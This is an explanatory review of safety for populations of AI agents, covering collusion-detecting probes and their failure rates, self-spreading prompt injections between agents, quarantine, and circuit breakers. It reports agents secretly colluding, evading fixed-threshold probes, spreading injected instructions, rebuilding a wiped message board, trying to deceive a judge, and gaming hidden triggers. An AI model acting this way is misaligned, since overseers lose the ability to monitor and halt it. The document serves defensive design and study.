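Nagaraj and Lee claim that no monitoring or intervention while the agents run can change the probability of an irreversible event, such as a payment that nobody can recall or the deletion of a database with no backup. If such events occur at a constant rate Λ, the probability of at least one in a period T is 1 − e^(−ΛT). At a rate of 1% a day over 30 days, that is about 26%. According to their theorem, adding monitors, taking readings more often or allowing more drastic interventions does not change this probability. Only removing the agent's ability to take the action reduces it.

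The result rests on these assumptions:

- The event takes no time. There is no interval between starting the action and being unable to undo it.
- Its rate depends only on which actions the agent is able to take.
- No intervention during operation changes that rate, or changes whether the agent is in its normal or its violating mode.

The argument depends almost entirely on the last assumption, which is almost the same as the conclusion. That assumption is also hard to accept for a halt, because a stopped agent can't send a payment. If the operator halts the agents on day 10 for any reason, exposure lasts 10 days instead of 30, and the probability falls from 26% to 9.5%.

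Nagaraj and Lee anticipate this objection. They reply that a halt helps only if it comes before the event, and that an operator can't react in time to an instantaneous event. This is right for a halt triggered by the event itself, but it doesn't cover one triggered by earlier warning signs. The case for halting on warning signs is stronger still if irreversible events are more likely once the agents have started to misbehave. Their paper allows the rate of these events to rise in that way, but the theorem then holds only because the operator still can't do anything about the misbehaviour.

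The Hugging Face attack fits their assumptions badly. The leak was irreversible because nobody can take back leaked data, but it came about 60 hours after the agents had set up a new message board, and OpenAI could have stopped them at any point in between. Their simulation gave the same probability under every policy, but it drew the times of the events independently of what the operator did, so it tests only the algebra, not the assumption.

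The first assumption also matters, because if the company holds every large payment for an hour before sending it, monitors have an hour to find the mistake. Nagaraj and Lee agree that this would work, but they classify a compulsory delay as prevention because the operator sets it up beforehand. The claim that only prevention works is therefore partly a matter of definition.

Monitoring can't prevent an irreversible act that comes without warning and takes effect at once. For such acts, the operator should remove the agent's ability to take the action or build in a delay. Trading firms already do this with limits that block an oversized order before it reaches the exchange. When there are warning signs, a halt can still prevent the harm.

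### Tests on groups of language-model agents

Mohsin and Rahman report some of the few detection and false-alarm rates for monitors of whole groups. They tested whether monitors can detect secret collusion, using 2,500 simulated committee decisions and 1,476 code reviews. In the committee task, three to eight agents discuss a case over four rounds and then vote for one of two options. In some runs, a hidden subset of the agents receives private instructions to push the group towards the option the evidence doesn't support.

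The monitors Mohsin and Rahman examined mostly use probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it writes. Earlier studies reported almost perfect results for probes, but Mohsin and Rahman suspected that these probes detected the instruction to collude rather than the decision to collude. So they added agents that received the same instruction and refused it.

The researchers report many results as AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen colluder a higher score than a randomly chosen non-colluder. Guessing gives 0.5. A published probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers. Their own version of a second published monitor flagged 88% of colluders but also 85% of refusers. Their best probe scored 1.00, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

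Simpler monitors had other weaknesses. A rule that looks only at the votes scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it, when there was still time to act. Monitors that read the conversation often had little evidence, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued openly for the chosen option before the vote.

The following rates show what the monitors caught before the vote when the researchers set them to raise a false alarm in 1% of the runs without collusion:

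| Monitor | Share of collusion attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Best reader of the agents' public positions | 5% |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely whether to collude | 45% |
| Live alarm based on probes | 93%, in the round when the instruction arrives |

The 93% mostly reflects the alarm detecting which agents have received the instruction, so the 45% is more informative about agents that decide to collude by themselves. If one group in a hundred colludes, then among 10,000 groups this probe would catch 45 of the 100 that collude and raise 99 false alarms among the 9,900 that don't, so only about three alarms in ten would be real. The false-alarm rate also no longer held when the researchers reworded the prompts, and they had to recalibrate the monitor. Agents may also adapt. In a study by Das and colleagues (2026) that the researchers cite, a probe with a fixed threshold caught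 fewer colluders after the colluders had been warned about it.

Results were better when the researchers trained the goal of colluding into the agents' weights, so that no instruction mentioned it. Probes then scored 0.995, even on messages written before any colluder had argued for its option in public. A probe compares an agent with labelled examples and not with its neighbours, so in principle it could flag every member of a group that shares a bad goal, which the immune-inspired method for robots can't do. But Mohsin and Rahman never tested a group in which all the agents collude.

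Their experiments test ways to find bad members, so they support exclusion more than a halt. In a population that exhausts a pool of calls or a fishery, no agent has a secret goal for a probe to find. Neither *AutoMonitor-Bench* nor Mohsin and Rahman give a detection rate for such a group, and Bisconti and colleagues have not yet tested their measures. Tests on such groups appear to be rare. An operator who sets an alarm on a population's total activity today can rely on good arithmetic but has hardly any published error rates to consult.

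### Who can see the whole population?

All the aggregate measures require data on the whole population, and often nobody has it. Suppose the thousand agents that share the pool belong to ten companies with a hundred agents each. On the day every agent makes 60 calls, each company sees 6,000 calls, well under its agents' combined limit of 10,000, and has no reason to worry. Only the service that owns the pool sees all 60,000. If the agents spread their calls over several services, or sell the same asset on several markets, perhaps nobody sees the total.

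Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels at which this problem arises. When one organisation runs every agent, it can monitor all of them. When several organisations share a platform under common rules, each can see and control only part of the system, so they must agree to pool their data. On the open internet, no one has authority over all the agents, and failures can appear across the whole population, beyond any one organisation's control.

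Nagaraj and Lee recommend that an operator keep a register of the model, prompts, tools and credentials each of its agents depends on. The operator could then calculate concentration and quickly see which agents a faulty update affects. If the agents have many owners, the register would have to cover every owner, including competitors who may not want to reveal which models they use.

A shared register also needs reliable identities, and Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the things still missing. The owner of the German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents took over could have counted the edits without knowing how many agents were making them. A sudden rise in the total would have been a usable trigger. But the owner would have had to know which edits came from the same agent to calculate the correlation between agents, or how many further actions each action sets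 off.

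## When is it enough to isolate part of a population of agents?

Quarantine works against faults that spread through the links it cuts. It is enough only if the fault cannot reach the remaining agents another way and the operator acts before the fault has spread too far.

### The threshold for an outbreak

Suppose each affected agent can reach 12 others and affects each of them with probability 0.15. It then affects 12 × 0.15 = 1.8 others on average. Each of those affects another 1.8, so the number of new cases per round grows from 1 to 1.8, 3.2, 5.8, 10.5 and 18.9. The fault keeps spreading until few unaffected agents remain.

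If the operator caps every agent at six contacts, the average number of new cases per case falls to 0.9, and each round tends to be smaller than the last. An outbreak from one agent then ends after 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 cases on average, counting the first. A cap of seven is too high because the average would be 1.05 and each round would tend to be larger than the last.

Outbreak sizes vary widely around the average of ten. With six contacts, the fault stops at the first agent 38% of the time (0.85⁶), and the standard deviation is about 28 cases. An outbreak of 50 agents therefore doesn't prove that the cap has failed.

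A late cap is much less effective. If each affected agent passes the fault to 1.8 others on average, about 41 agents are affected after five rounds, and the newest 19 have yet to pass it on. If the cap starts then, each of the 19 leads to ten cases on average, including itself, and the total reaches about 211. Cutting all links then would keep the total at about 41.

Nagaraj and Lee use the same threshold for fleets whose agents have random links to one another. If an agent has c links on average and a compromise crosses each link with probability q, a large outbreak is possible only when β = cq is above 1. Such an outbreak reaches a fraction S of the fleet, where S = 1 − e^(−βS). For β = 1.8, S is about 73%.

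An operator can also divide the fleet into sealed blocks while leaving each agent as many contacts as before. This doesn't lower β, so an outbreak still spreads through the block where it starts, but it can't reach the others. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation with β = 2, the worst outbreak fell from 80% of the fleet to 20% with four blocks and 5% with sixteen. These figures assume that the fault starts in one place. If an attacker plants it in all sixteen blocks, the outbreak reaches 80% of the fleet again.

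### Persuasion as a second channel

Agents with no technical connection may still be able to send each other text. Nagaraj and Lee treat persuasion as a second network alongside the technical one. A compromised agent asks another agent to do something and gives a pretext that makes the request look authorised. The second agent, though not faulty itself, carries out the request with its own legitimate permissions.

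If each agent can address c′ others and each of them complies with probability p, the threshold applies to the sum cq + c′p. If cq is 0.8 and c′p is 0.4, the sum is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. If c′p is also 0.8, it can reach 64%. Checking only the technical links would miss this risk, because cq alone is below the threshold. In the example with six contacts, the technical links already contribute 0.9, so the fleet would reach the threshold if each agent could address ten others that each comply one time in a hundred.

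When c′p alone is above 1, an operator who divides only the technical network can't contain the outbreak, however many blocks there are.

Adding the two numbers assumes that a persuaded agent spreads the fault by both routes. If it can pass on only the pretext, the threshold applies to the larger number instead of the sum, and a fleet with 0.8 and 0.4 stays below it. Nagaraj and Lee think that persuaded agents in a shared workspace usually spread the fault by both routes, because the harmful action is often to write something that other agents will read. Their parameters are illustrative, so an operator would have to measure p for real agents.

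### How readily do faults spread between language-model agents?

Anderson traces this line of research to at least 2024, when Lee and Tiwari studied self-perpetuating prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that an agent finds in data, such as an email or a web page, and mistakes for an instruction. It perpetuates itself if the instruction also makes the agent pass the text on.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would spread an idea because another agent had persuaded them of it. To find texts that spread well, they had a language model rewrite the most successful candidates over many generations.

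In the first set-up, six coding agents shared a project, and one had instructions to spread an ideology. The ideologies ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. Another agent counted as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. AI supremacy spread among copies of DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could reach only one other agent, which could reach the rest, the idea rarely spread beyond that second agent.

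The second set-up was a chain of meetings between pairs of agents. After each meeting the researchers wiped the agents' context (the text a model has in view), so an idea could survive only in an agent's files. This experiment gives a direct estimate of the threshold for spreading. If an infected agent passes the idea on in a fraction p of its meetings, the idea spreads when agents meet more than 1/p others.

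For messages that asked agents to take a specific action, p depended heavily on where the agent had stored the message. Agents that had copied it into their standing-instructions file passed it on in 55% of meetings, so two contacts per agent would be enough for an outbreak. Agents that had stored it in other files passed it on in only 17% of meetings, so an outbreak would require six contacts per agent. It therefore makes sense to stop agents from editing their own standing instructions, even if they keep all their contacts.

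A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions worked even better. Agents with the warning were immune, and the researchers couldn't breed a text that got past it. Some warned agents persuaded their infected partners to remove the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited for now, and Anderson says it is currently easy to mitigate. He adds that the result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread in a real population. A warning against strange manifestos may also do little to stop a false bug report that looks like ordinary work.

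The closest thing to a real-world test is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of them at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts there to start a self-spreading idea, but no evidence that any had been very successful. They also built a local imitation of the site, where their search failed to produce a text that spread by persuasion alone. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, unrelated posts diluted the effect, and infected agents reposted only weakened versions. A hybrid that relied partly on a conventional computer virus had moderate success with one model. The number of attempted injections on such a site is therefore a poor measure of the danger of an outbreak, which depends on how many further agents each infected agent affects.

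A fault that spreads without any visible message would be harder to stop. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) exploited the hidden associations a model can have between unrelated things, such as a particular three-digit number and lions. They told the first of six agents in a chain to favour such a number and to spread its preference. Each agent talked only to the next, and the researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal. They then asked every agent for its favourite animal.

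Averaged over ten chosen numbers, the first agent running the small model Qwen2.5-7B named the lion about 20 times as often as it did after conversations about random numbers. The second agent named it 6.3 times as often, and the sixth 2.1 times as often. The effect on honesty was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, the last one correctly answered 73.8% of questions about common misconceptions after numbers chosen to make it less truthful, and 74.2% after numbers chosen to make it more truthful.

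A filter for harmful content would detect nothing in these conversations, but cutting the link between agents would still stop the bias from passing between them. The bias also fades along the chain, so at these strengths it looks more like a local problem than one that spreads through the whole population.

### The tools of isolation

An operator can isolate agents in several ways, each of which leaves something open:

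| Tool | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted channels | Each agent can contact only the agents on its list | Shared files and websites that agents can write to |
| Tagging data by origin | A label shows whether text comes from the agent's owner, another agent or the web | Agents that believe false information even when they know its source |
| Separate contexts | Each agent or task starts without text from the others | Files that survive from one task to the next |
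| Revoked credentials | The agent loses its keys to other systems | Messages to other agents, and accounts the operator doesn't know about |
| Read-only operation | The agent can read but can't send or change anything | The agent can still pick up the fault |

Read-only operation suits agents that may already have the fault, because it stops them from passing it on. Healthy agents need limits on what they read, so that they don't pick up the fault.

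Tags need enforcement to be reliable. Nagaraj and Lee recommend that a request from another agent should never carry the owner's permissions, so that persuading an agent isn't enough to authorise an action. Tags also seem to help without enforcement, since agents in the *Mind Viruses* experiments picked up far fewer ideas when their instructions presented the conversation as taking place on a social network.

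*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found that four defences built into the architecture of a six-agent system together cut the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2% across 14 attack routes. If these rates applied to every contact between agents, the largest safe number of contacts would rise from 3 to 23. This is only a rough guide because the rates cover very different attacks, but it shows that an operator can sometimes make the links between agents safer instead of cutting them.

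Cutting links blocks help as well as collaboration. A warned agent can't cure a partner it can't talk to, and in the simulated fishery, agents that couldn't communicate overused the resource more. The agents themselves shouldn't choose whom to isolate. In one of the *Mind Viruses* runs, infected agents planned to isolate the one colleague that hadn't joined them.

### Removing messages instead of agents

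A more selective form of isolation keeps the agents connected but removes particular messages from what they read. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) presents a method for choosing which messages to remove when several that look harmless together lead an agent to break a rule.

Let h be how strongly the model favours the forbidden action over the permitted one, measured as log-odds. For each message i in the full set M, the method calculates two scores:

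- Necessity is h(M) − h(M without i), the support that disappears when the message does.
- Sufficiency is h(i alone) − h(no messages), the support that the message provides by itself.

If two reports are each enough to convince an agent to switch off a safety log, removing only one does not change the agent's decision, just as replacing one agent does not fix a collective fault. The method therefore also tests combinations of messages from a shortlist of up to eight and picks the smallest group whose removal takes away the support for the decision.

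Chidichimo tested it on 1,670 artificial conversations:

| Messages removed | Violations that remained |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Random messages, as many as the method removes | 88% |
| The single most necessary message | 45% |
| The group chosen by the method | 6% |

When three messages were interchangeable, removing the most necessary one left violations at 99%, whereas removing the chosen group of messages cut them to 10%. In a more realistic test, where agents wrote their own messages, 61% of the violations had this kind of redundant support. Cutting off one sender would often fail too, because other agents would already have repeated the claim.

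The method doesn't distinguish wrong decisions from correct ones, so somebody has to identify the bad decision first. In recorded games where agents had to find a hidden impostor, it also reduced correct votes against the impostor, from 92% to 54%. It becomes less effective in longer conversations, which is a serious limitation for populations that exchange tens of thousands of messages.

### When both sides of the barrier fail

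Isolating agents doesn't contain a common-cause fault, because the fault doesn't spread from one agent to another. Suppose a company divides a thousand sales agents into ten sealed blocks, and every agent reads the same price list each morning. If the list has an error, all ten blocks sell at the wrong price even though the barriers between them hold. The same happens if the error is in the model the agents share. OpenAI's agents are a partial example, because after their message board was wiped, new agents with the same model built another within a day.

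The operator has to separate the agents from the cause instead, for example by withdrawing the price list. Releasing changes in stages keeps most agents away from the cause in advance. If 50 of the thousand agents receive each new list or model first, a fault that shows up quickly harms only those 50. Nagaraj and Lee recommend staged releases for this reason. But a fault that takes a month to appear will spread to more agents if the next stage starts after a week.

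An operator could tell a spreading fault from a common cause by keeping a few agents that share the model and inputs of the rest but have no contact with them. If only the connected agents fail, the fault is probably spreading through their links, and quarantine should help. Quarantine won't help if the isolated agents fail at the same rate and time as the others.

Barriers are also weak against agents that imitate one another more under stress. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of such a fleet, harm in the worst 5% of cases exceeds the average by 0.12 when the fleet is undivided, by 0.023 when it is split into 16 separate groups, and by 0.011 when it is split into 64. Even this slow improvement requires stress to affect each group independently, which is unrealistic in a market-wide panic.

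### Different models as an alternative

Running different models can stop an outbreak without cutting any links, if a fault that affects one model often fails on another. Suppose k models are equally common, agents mix at random, and the fault crosses between different models r times as easily as between copies of the same one. The 1.8 further cases in the first example then become

1.8 × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

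With two models and a fault that never crosses between them, the result is 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. If the fault crosses between models half as easily as it spreads within one (r = 0.5), the result is 1.35 with two models and 1.125 with four, and it takes ten models to bring it below 1.

How easily a fault spreads between different models depends on the fault. Weckbecker and colleagues note that a hidden association belongs to a particular model, so a different model may repeat the number without acquiring the preference. Persuasion spreads more easily. Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved their action messages on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the messages usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too, and GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. A population running entirely on Sonnet would be safer against such messages than a mixed one, but it would be fully exposed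 to any fault in that model.

Diversity also has drawbacks. The operator has to test instructions and tools on every model, and with four models there are ten pairings of agents to check, counting pairs of the same model. Some of the work goes to a model that isn't the best for it. A weaker model can also endanger the rest, as when a single GPT-4o-mini ruined the fishery for four copies of GPT-4-turbo. The wrong price list would still cause errors in every model that relied on it.

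It is easier to start with the monitors, since there are fewer of them and they don't have to collaborate with the agents. Anderson recommends always running them on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another family. He says that developers usually choose a different model but rarely one from another family.

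## How would a circuit breaker for AI agents be built?

Quarantine doesn't help against a fault that every agent shares, so an operator also needs a way to slow or pause the whole population. Two groups of researchers have proposed adapting stock exchanges' circuit breakers for this purpose.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) start from the possibility that a network of limited agents could together reach a general intelligence that none of them has alone. They propose that such agents deal with one another inside a controlled market with circuit breakers. Software would monitor the market for a rapid increase in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of a resource, or a jump in the rate at which agents create new tools. The mildest responses would be to raise the cost of transactions or limit how often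 the fastest agents can make requests, and the strongest would be to pause all non-essential activity. The market would return to full operation once the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, contained.

Reid and colleagues propose similar steps, from rate limits to a system-wide pause, when total use of a shared resource passes a threshold. They also want hard limits on how fast each agent can act and how much it can consume in total. A compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market gives a breaker time to work, as does a clearance period in which the agent's owner can still cancel a deal.

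Neither group gives thresholds. Tomašev and colleagues say many of their measures still need to be developed, so a designer has to work out most of the details.

### What to measure, and for which agents

The operator needs a measure for each resource the agents share. A share price reflects what all the traders in a market are doing, but no single number does this for agents that book deliveries, write code and answer customers.

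The operator should track how long the worst-off agent has been waiting for capacity, as well as measuring overload. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports 43 experiments in which a total of 154 language-model agents competed for limited capacity. Some cautious agents went without capacity for up to 100 rounds. An overload alarm would not detect this, because an agent that gets no capacity does not add to the load.

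The trigger should not depend on a language model's judgement, because the model takes time to respond and misleading text can influence it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes safeguards for a simulated market in which language-model agents trade. One safeguard freezes new orders after a sharp fall in price without waiting for any model to respond. Another stops agents that have lost too much, and it takes its prices from the broker, not from text the agents receive. Simple counts also cost little to run. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

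The breaker must cover every place the agents can turn to. If a marketplace closes only its busiest seller, the agents will crowd the next one, just as orders moved to other exchanges when one exchange slowed trading in 2010.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose a program checks the trigger every minute and wrongly calls a halt once in 10,000 checks. A week has 10,080 minutes, so the system halts for no reason about once a week. If a real collective fault occurs once a year, 52 of 53 halts are false, and staff will soon get used to overriding them. To keep false halts to one a year, the program can err only once in about 526,000 checks.

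Requiring two bad readings in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent, because a broken sensor usually stays broken. If half of all false readings last until the next check, two in a row occur about every two weeks, whereas with independent errors this would happen only once in 100 million checks, or about every 190 years.

A threshold that looks reasonable can still cause frequent false alarms. The price freeze in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* lasts ten minutes and starts when the price falls by more than three standard deviations of its calm one-minute movements. If those movements follow a normal distribution, chance alone would trigger a freeze about once every 740 minutes, or roughly every two trading days. Real prices make extreme moves more often than a normal distribution predicts.

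A threshold also has to stay fixed during an emergency. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) describes software that splits an overloaded agent's tools between two new agents when the load exceeds a threshold on three checks in a row. At first, the program kept recalculating the threshold as the 95th percentile of all readings so far. During a long overload, the threshold rose along with the load, so the trigger never fired. The developers fixed this by calculating the threshold from the first 20 readings and freezing it.

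Normal load exceeds its 95th percentile in one check out of 20, so three independent readings in a row exceed it about once in 8,000. With a check every minute, this would cause a false alarm about every six days, which is tolerable for splitting one agent but not for halting a population. Twenty readings are also too few to locate the 95th percentile accurately. A frozen threshold can also go out of date, as the US exchanges' fixed-point thresholds did. It makes sense to keep the threshold fixed from day to day and review it on a schedule, using data from periods without faults.

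A stricter threshold doesn't always mean less harm. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a simulation with five settings of a circuit breaker, where a lower threshold is stricter:

| Threshold | Harm score ("toxicity") | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38.2 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 108.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 143.9 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147.0 |

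Thresholds of 0.65 and 0.80 gave identical results, probably because the breaker never tripped at either. Compared with these, a threshold of 0.35 reduced the harm score by 8% and welfare by 26%. The strictest threshold reduced welfare by 74% without reducing the harm score. These numbers apply only to this simulation, but they are a good reason to test several thresholds before choosing one.

### Why mild responses may do nothing

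Higher transaction costs, one of the mild responses that Tomašev and colleagues suggest, did badly in the same simulation. Raising a transaction tax from zero to 30% cut welfare by 47%, and the harm score rose slightly, from 0.294 to 0.313. A temporary charge on only the fastest agents might do better.

Another weakness of charges is that agents that are alike all respond at the same threshold. If every agent switches to a seller that is 10 cents cheaper, a switching fee of 9 cents stops none of them and a fee of 11 cents stops them all. A population of people would respond more gradually, because people differ in how much they care about 10 cents.

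Some evidence suggests that language-model agents respond in this abrupt way. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports 104 runs in which populations settled into one of several stable patterns. An intervention either moved a population into a different pattern or had no measurable effect. In one exploratory comparison, raising one incentive by 8% had no effect, but lowering the competing incentive by the same amount changed the outcome completely. These results come from a single simulated environment.

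Limiting quantities is therefore safer than raising prices, because a cap on the number of switches works however strong the agents' incentive to switch. Each mild step also needs a deadline, after which the breaker moves to the next step if the metric hasn't improved.

### A safe state for half-finished work

A stock exchange can hold orders during a halt, but stopping an agent partway through a task can do damage. If an agent is moving customer records between two databases and stops after deleting them from the first but before writing them to the second, the records are lost. The circuit breaker should let each agent finish or undo its current step, but not start another. Permissions that expire, as in robot swarms, can enforce this if each one covers a single step.

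Partnership on AI lists three factors that determine how closely an agent needs monitoring: what is at stake, whether its actions can be reversed, and what its design allows it to do. The same factors can help an operator decide what to stop first. Payments, deletions and outgoing messages are hard to reverse, so the operator should hold them at the first sign of trouble. Work in a test environment can usually continue for longer.

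Some agents control things that can't be left alone. If an agent regulates the temperature of a cold store, switching it off may spoil the food. Its safe state is a handover to a simple thermostat, which the owner has to install beforehand.

Tomašev and colleagues exempt essential activity from the pause but do not define it. Owners have an incentive to call their own agents essential, so the operator should register exemptions in advance and limit their number. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that the operator has to track work that agents have passed on to others. Otherwise the agent ordered to stop may do so while its helpers carry on.

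### A worked design: 900 agents looking for the cheapest courier

Reid and colleagues describe a market in which buying agents all switch to the cheapest seller. That seller responds by raising its price, and the agents move on to the next seller. The following example adds numbers.

A marketplace has three courier firms, A, B and C, and 900 buying agents that each book one delivery per five-minute round. Each firm charges $10 and has 300 bookings per round. A firm can handle 400 at its normal price. Each booking above 400 adds one cent to the price all its customers pay in that round, and the firm takes two rounds to lower the price again. An agent changes firm only if it sees a lower price elsewhere. If two firms are equally cheap, it picks the one listed first.

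Firm A then lowers its normal price by 10 cents:

| Round | Firm that all 900 agents choose | Price they pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $14.90 |
| 2 | B | $15.00 |
| 3 | C | $15.00 |
| 4 | A | $14.90 |

A 10-cent discount has raised everyone's price by about half, which costs the buyers around $4,500 per round. No agent is faulty, and removing any one of them would lower the price by only one cent.

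Real language-model agents can move together like this. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested groups of 16 agents with two simulated servers, one that could process six jobs per round and one that could process two. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see the previous round's traffic, all 16 chose the larger server. The ten it rejected all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting then all moved back. This happened in all 12 groups. When the researchers hid the traffic figures, most of the rejected agents tried the larger server again, and the groups finished sooner.

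A breaker for the courier marketplace could have three levels. The marketplace collects each round's bookings and checks them before passing them on, which is a short version of the compulsory delay.

| Level | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | More than 30% of agents want to change firm, and more than 60% of all bookings would go to one firm | At most 90 agents, chosen at random, may change firm per round; the others stay where they are |
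| Pause | The average price is more than 25% above the day's earlier average for two rounds in a row | Non-urgent bookings wait for 15 minutes, and owners may cancel them; the marketplace divides urgent ones among the firms |
| Halt | A second pause becomes necessary within two hours | Non-urgent bookings wait until a named person restarts the system |

In round 1, 600 of the 900 agents (67%) would change firm and all the bookings would go to A, so the slowdown starts before any price has risen. The breaker needs both conditions to avoid false alarms. If C went bankrupt, 33% of the agents would have to change firm. If they split evenly between A and B, neither firm would get more than half the bookings, so the breaker would not trip.

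With the limit of 90, A gets 390 bookings in the first round and 480 in the second, when its price reaches $10.70. The agents then begin to leave. They keep moving between firms, but nobody pays more than $10.90. The pause is for problems the limit can't solve, such as an error in the firms' pricing software.

### A staggered restart

Suppose the marketplace pauses, and 30 of the 900 bookings in each round are urgent. After three rounds, 3 × 870 = 2,610 bookings are waiting. If the marketplace released them all together with the next 900, the firms would have to handle 3,510. Even if these were split equally, each firm would get 1,170 and the price would be around $17.70, higher than during the original fault. If all the agents chose A, they would pay $41.

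At normal prices, the three firms can handle 1,200 bookings per round, which is 300 more than usual. Releasing 240 of the waiting bookings per round gives each firm 380 bookings and leaves a small margin. Clearing the backlog then takes 11 rounds, or 55 minutes. A 15-minute pause therefore disrupts deliveries for 70 minutes, which is a long disruption to accept every week for a false halt.

The marketplace should assign each waiting booking to a round and a firm, because agents are unlikely to spread out by themselves. Ezaki and colleagues tested whether nine agents would spread out when they had one round left to finish their jobs. A server that had just recovered could process six jobs and the other server two, so eight jobs were possible. Once the agents had seen evidence that the first server was working again, those running on four of the five models sent nearly every request to it and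 completed only about six jobs. In a separate test of two models, telling the agents how many others were competing did not solve the problem.

Giving each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for, raised the average number of jobs completed from 6.00 to 7.25 with GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It had no effect on Claude Haiku 5.5, and in another test Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that contained a number. GPT-6.1 Sol did worse when all nine agents got the same number than when they got none. When a rule told each agent which server to use for its number, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. GPT-6 Luna did not benefit in the same way, so it is safer for the marketplace to assign the servers itself.

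Agents may also never come back. In another test, two models under the ordinary instructions had an outdated report that still listed a recovered server as down, and in 1,152 decisions they never tried that server. A restart therefore needs a clear announcement that gives each agent a time to return.

Stock exchanges reopen after a fixed pause, during which new buyers may arrive. A fixed pause is less likely to work for copies of one model, which will probably repeat their behaviour if nothing has changed. Tomašev and colleagues are right to require an explanation before reopening. The courier marketplace could also let 45 of the 900 agents choose freely as a test. If all 45 pick the same firm, the limit on switching should stay in place.

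### What carries over from swarms and markets

| | Robot swarm | US stock market | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate measure | Share of robots out of position | Fall in the S&P 500 | Depends on the task: calls, spending, switching between sellers |
| Safe state | Landed, or hovering while the battery lasts | Orders wait | Bookings wait, half-finished changes are completed or undone, and physical systems go to a backup controller |
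| Who is bound | Every robot under the operator's control | Every US stock exchange | Usually only the agents of one operator or platform |
| Restart | The operator decides, preferably in groups | After a fixed time, by auction | After a change that addresses the cause, in stages |

Halting on a total works best for agents that trade or make bookings, because their orders can wait like those on an exchange. It suits agents that do many different jobs less well. A market-wide halt responds to one public price and leaves every trader in much the same position, but a pause of all agents might stop one that is shopping, one that is repairing software and one that is running a cold store. Separate breakers for particular resources are therefore more sensible than one for everything, with a general pause as a last resort.

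Operators of AI agents can test a circuit breaker's threshold before using it by running copies of their agents in a simulation and seeing how the copies react, which a stock exchange can't do with human traders.

### Should the triggers be secret?

US exchanges publish their thresholds, but Reid and colleagues want to hide the triggers of resource breakers so that agents can't game them. Tomašev and colleagues also favour hidden triggers, and want them to change over time, because they expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by spacing out their transactions. In robot simulations by Zakir and colleagues, attackers did much the same with the blockchain filter.

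Staying below a threshold is harmless if the threshold measures the harm itself. Agents that keep their total at 49,900 calls from a pool of 50,000 are doing what the operator wants. Telling them the limit can prevent the fault, as it did in the simulated fishery. But if the threshold measures only a warning sign, agents can reduce the sign and keep doing harm. A group planning an attack could send fewer, longer messages to stay below a limit on the number of messages. Keeping the threshold secret is useful in that case, but much less useful for resource use, where Reid and colleagues ask for it.

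The magnet effect seems to be a reason to keep the threshold secret, because traders can rush to sell before a halt only if they know roughly when it will come. But the evidence for this effect in real markets is mixed, and a secret threshold could make the rush start earlier. Suppose traders know only that a halt will come between a 5% and a 10% fall, with every point equally likely. When the market is down 5%, the next one-point fall has a 20% chance of triggering the halt. If the threshold were published as 7%, traders would know that the next one-point fall could not trigger it.

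A better design removes the agents' reason to rush before a halt. If each of a thousand agents keeps its right to 50 calls after the halt, it gains nothing by making them early.

A fixed threshold is also hard to keep secret. Agents can find it by raising their load a little each day until the system halts, and one agent can then tell all the others in a single message. Agents may also guess wrongly about hidden rules, as OpenAI's agents did when they tried to deceive a judge that didn't exist.

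Owners need to know what can halt their agents to prepare a safe state for them. An operator should publish what it measures, how it will respond and how it will restart the system. It should also publish the exact threshold when it measures the harm itself. For warning signs, it could publish a range, pick a threshold from it at random each day, and reveal that threshold after a halt so that owners can check that the operator followed its own rule.

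## Can agents that each accept shutdown resist it as a group?

A circuit breaker that only tells agents to stop depends on their cooperation. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Developers mostly test agents for this one at a time, and agents that each pass may still fail as a group.

### Why an uncertain agent would leave its off switch alone

The usual argument that an agent could accept shutdown willingly comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the game, an agent can take an action at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either approves the action or switches the agent off. The agent's only goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

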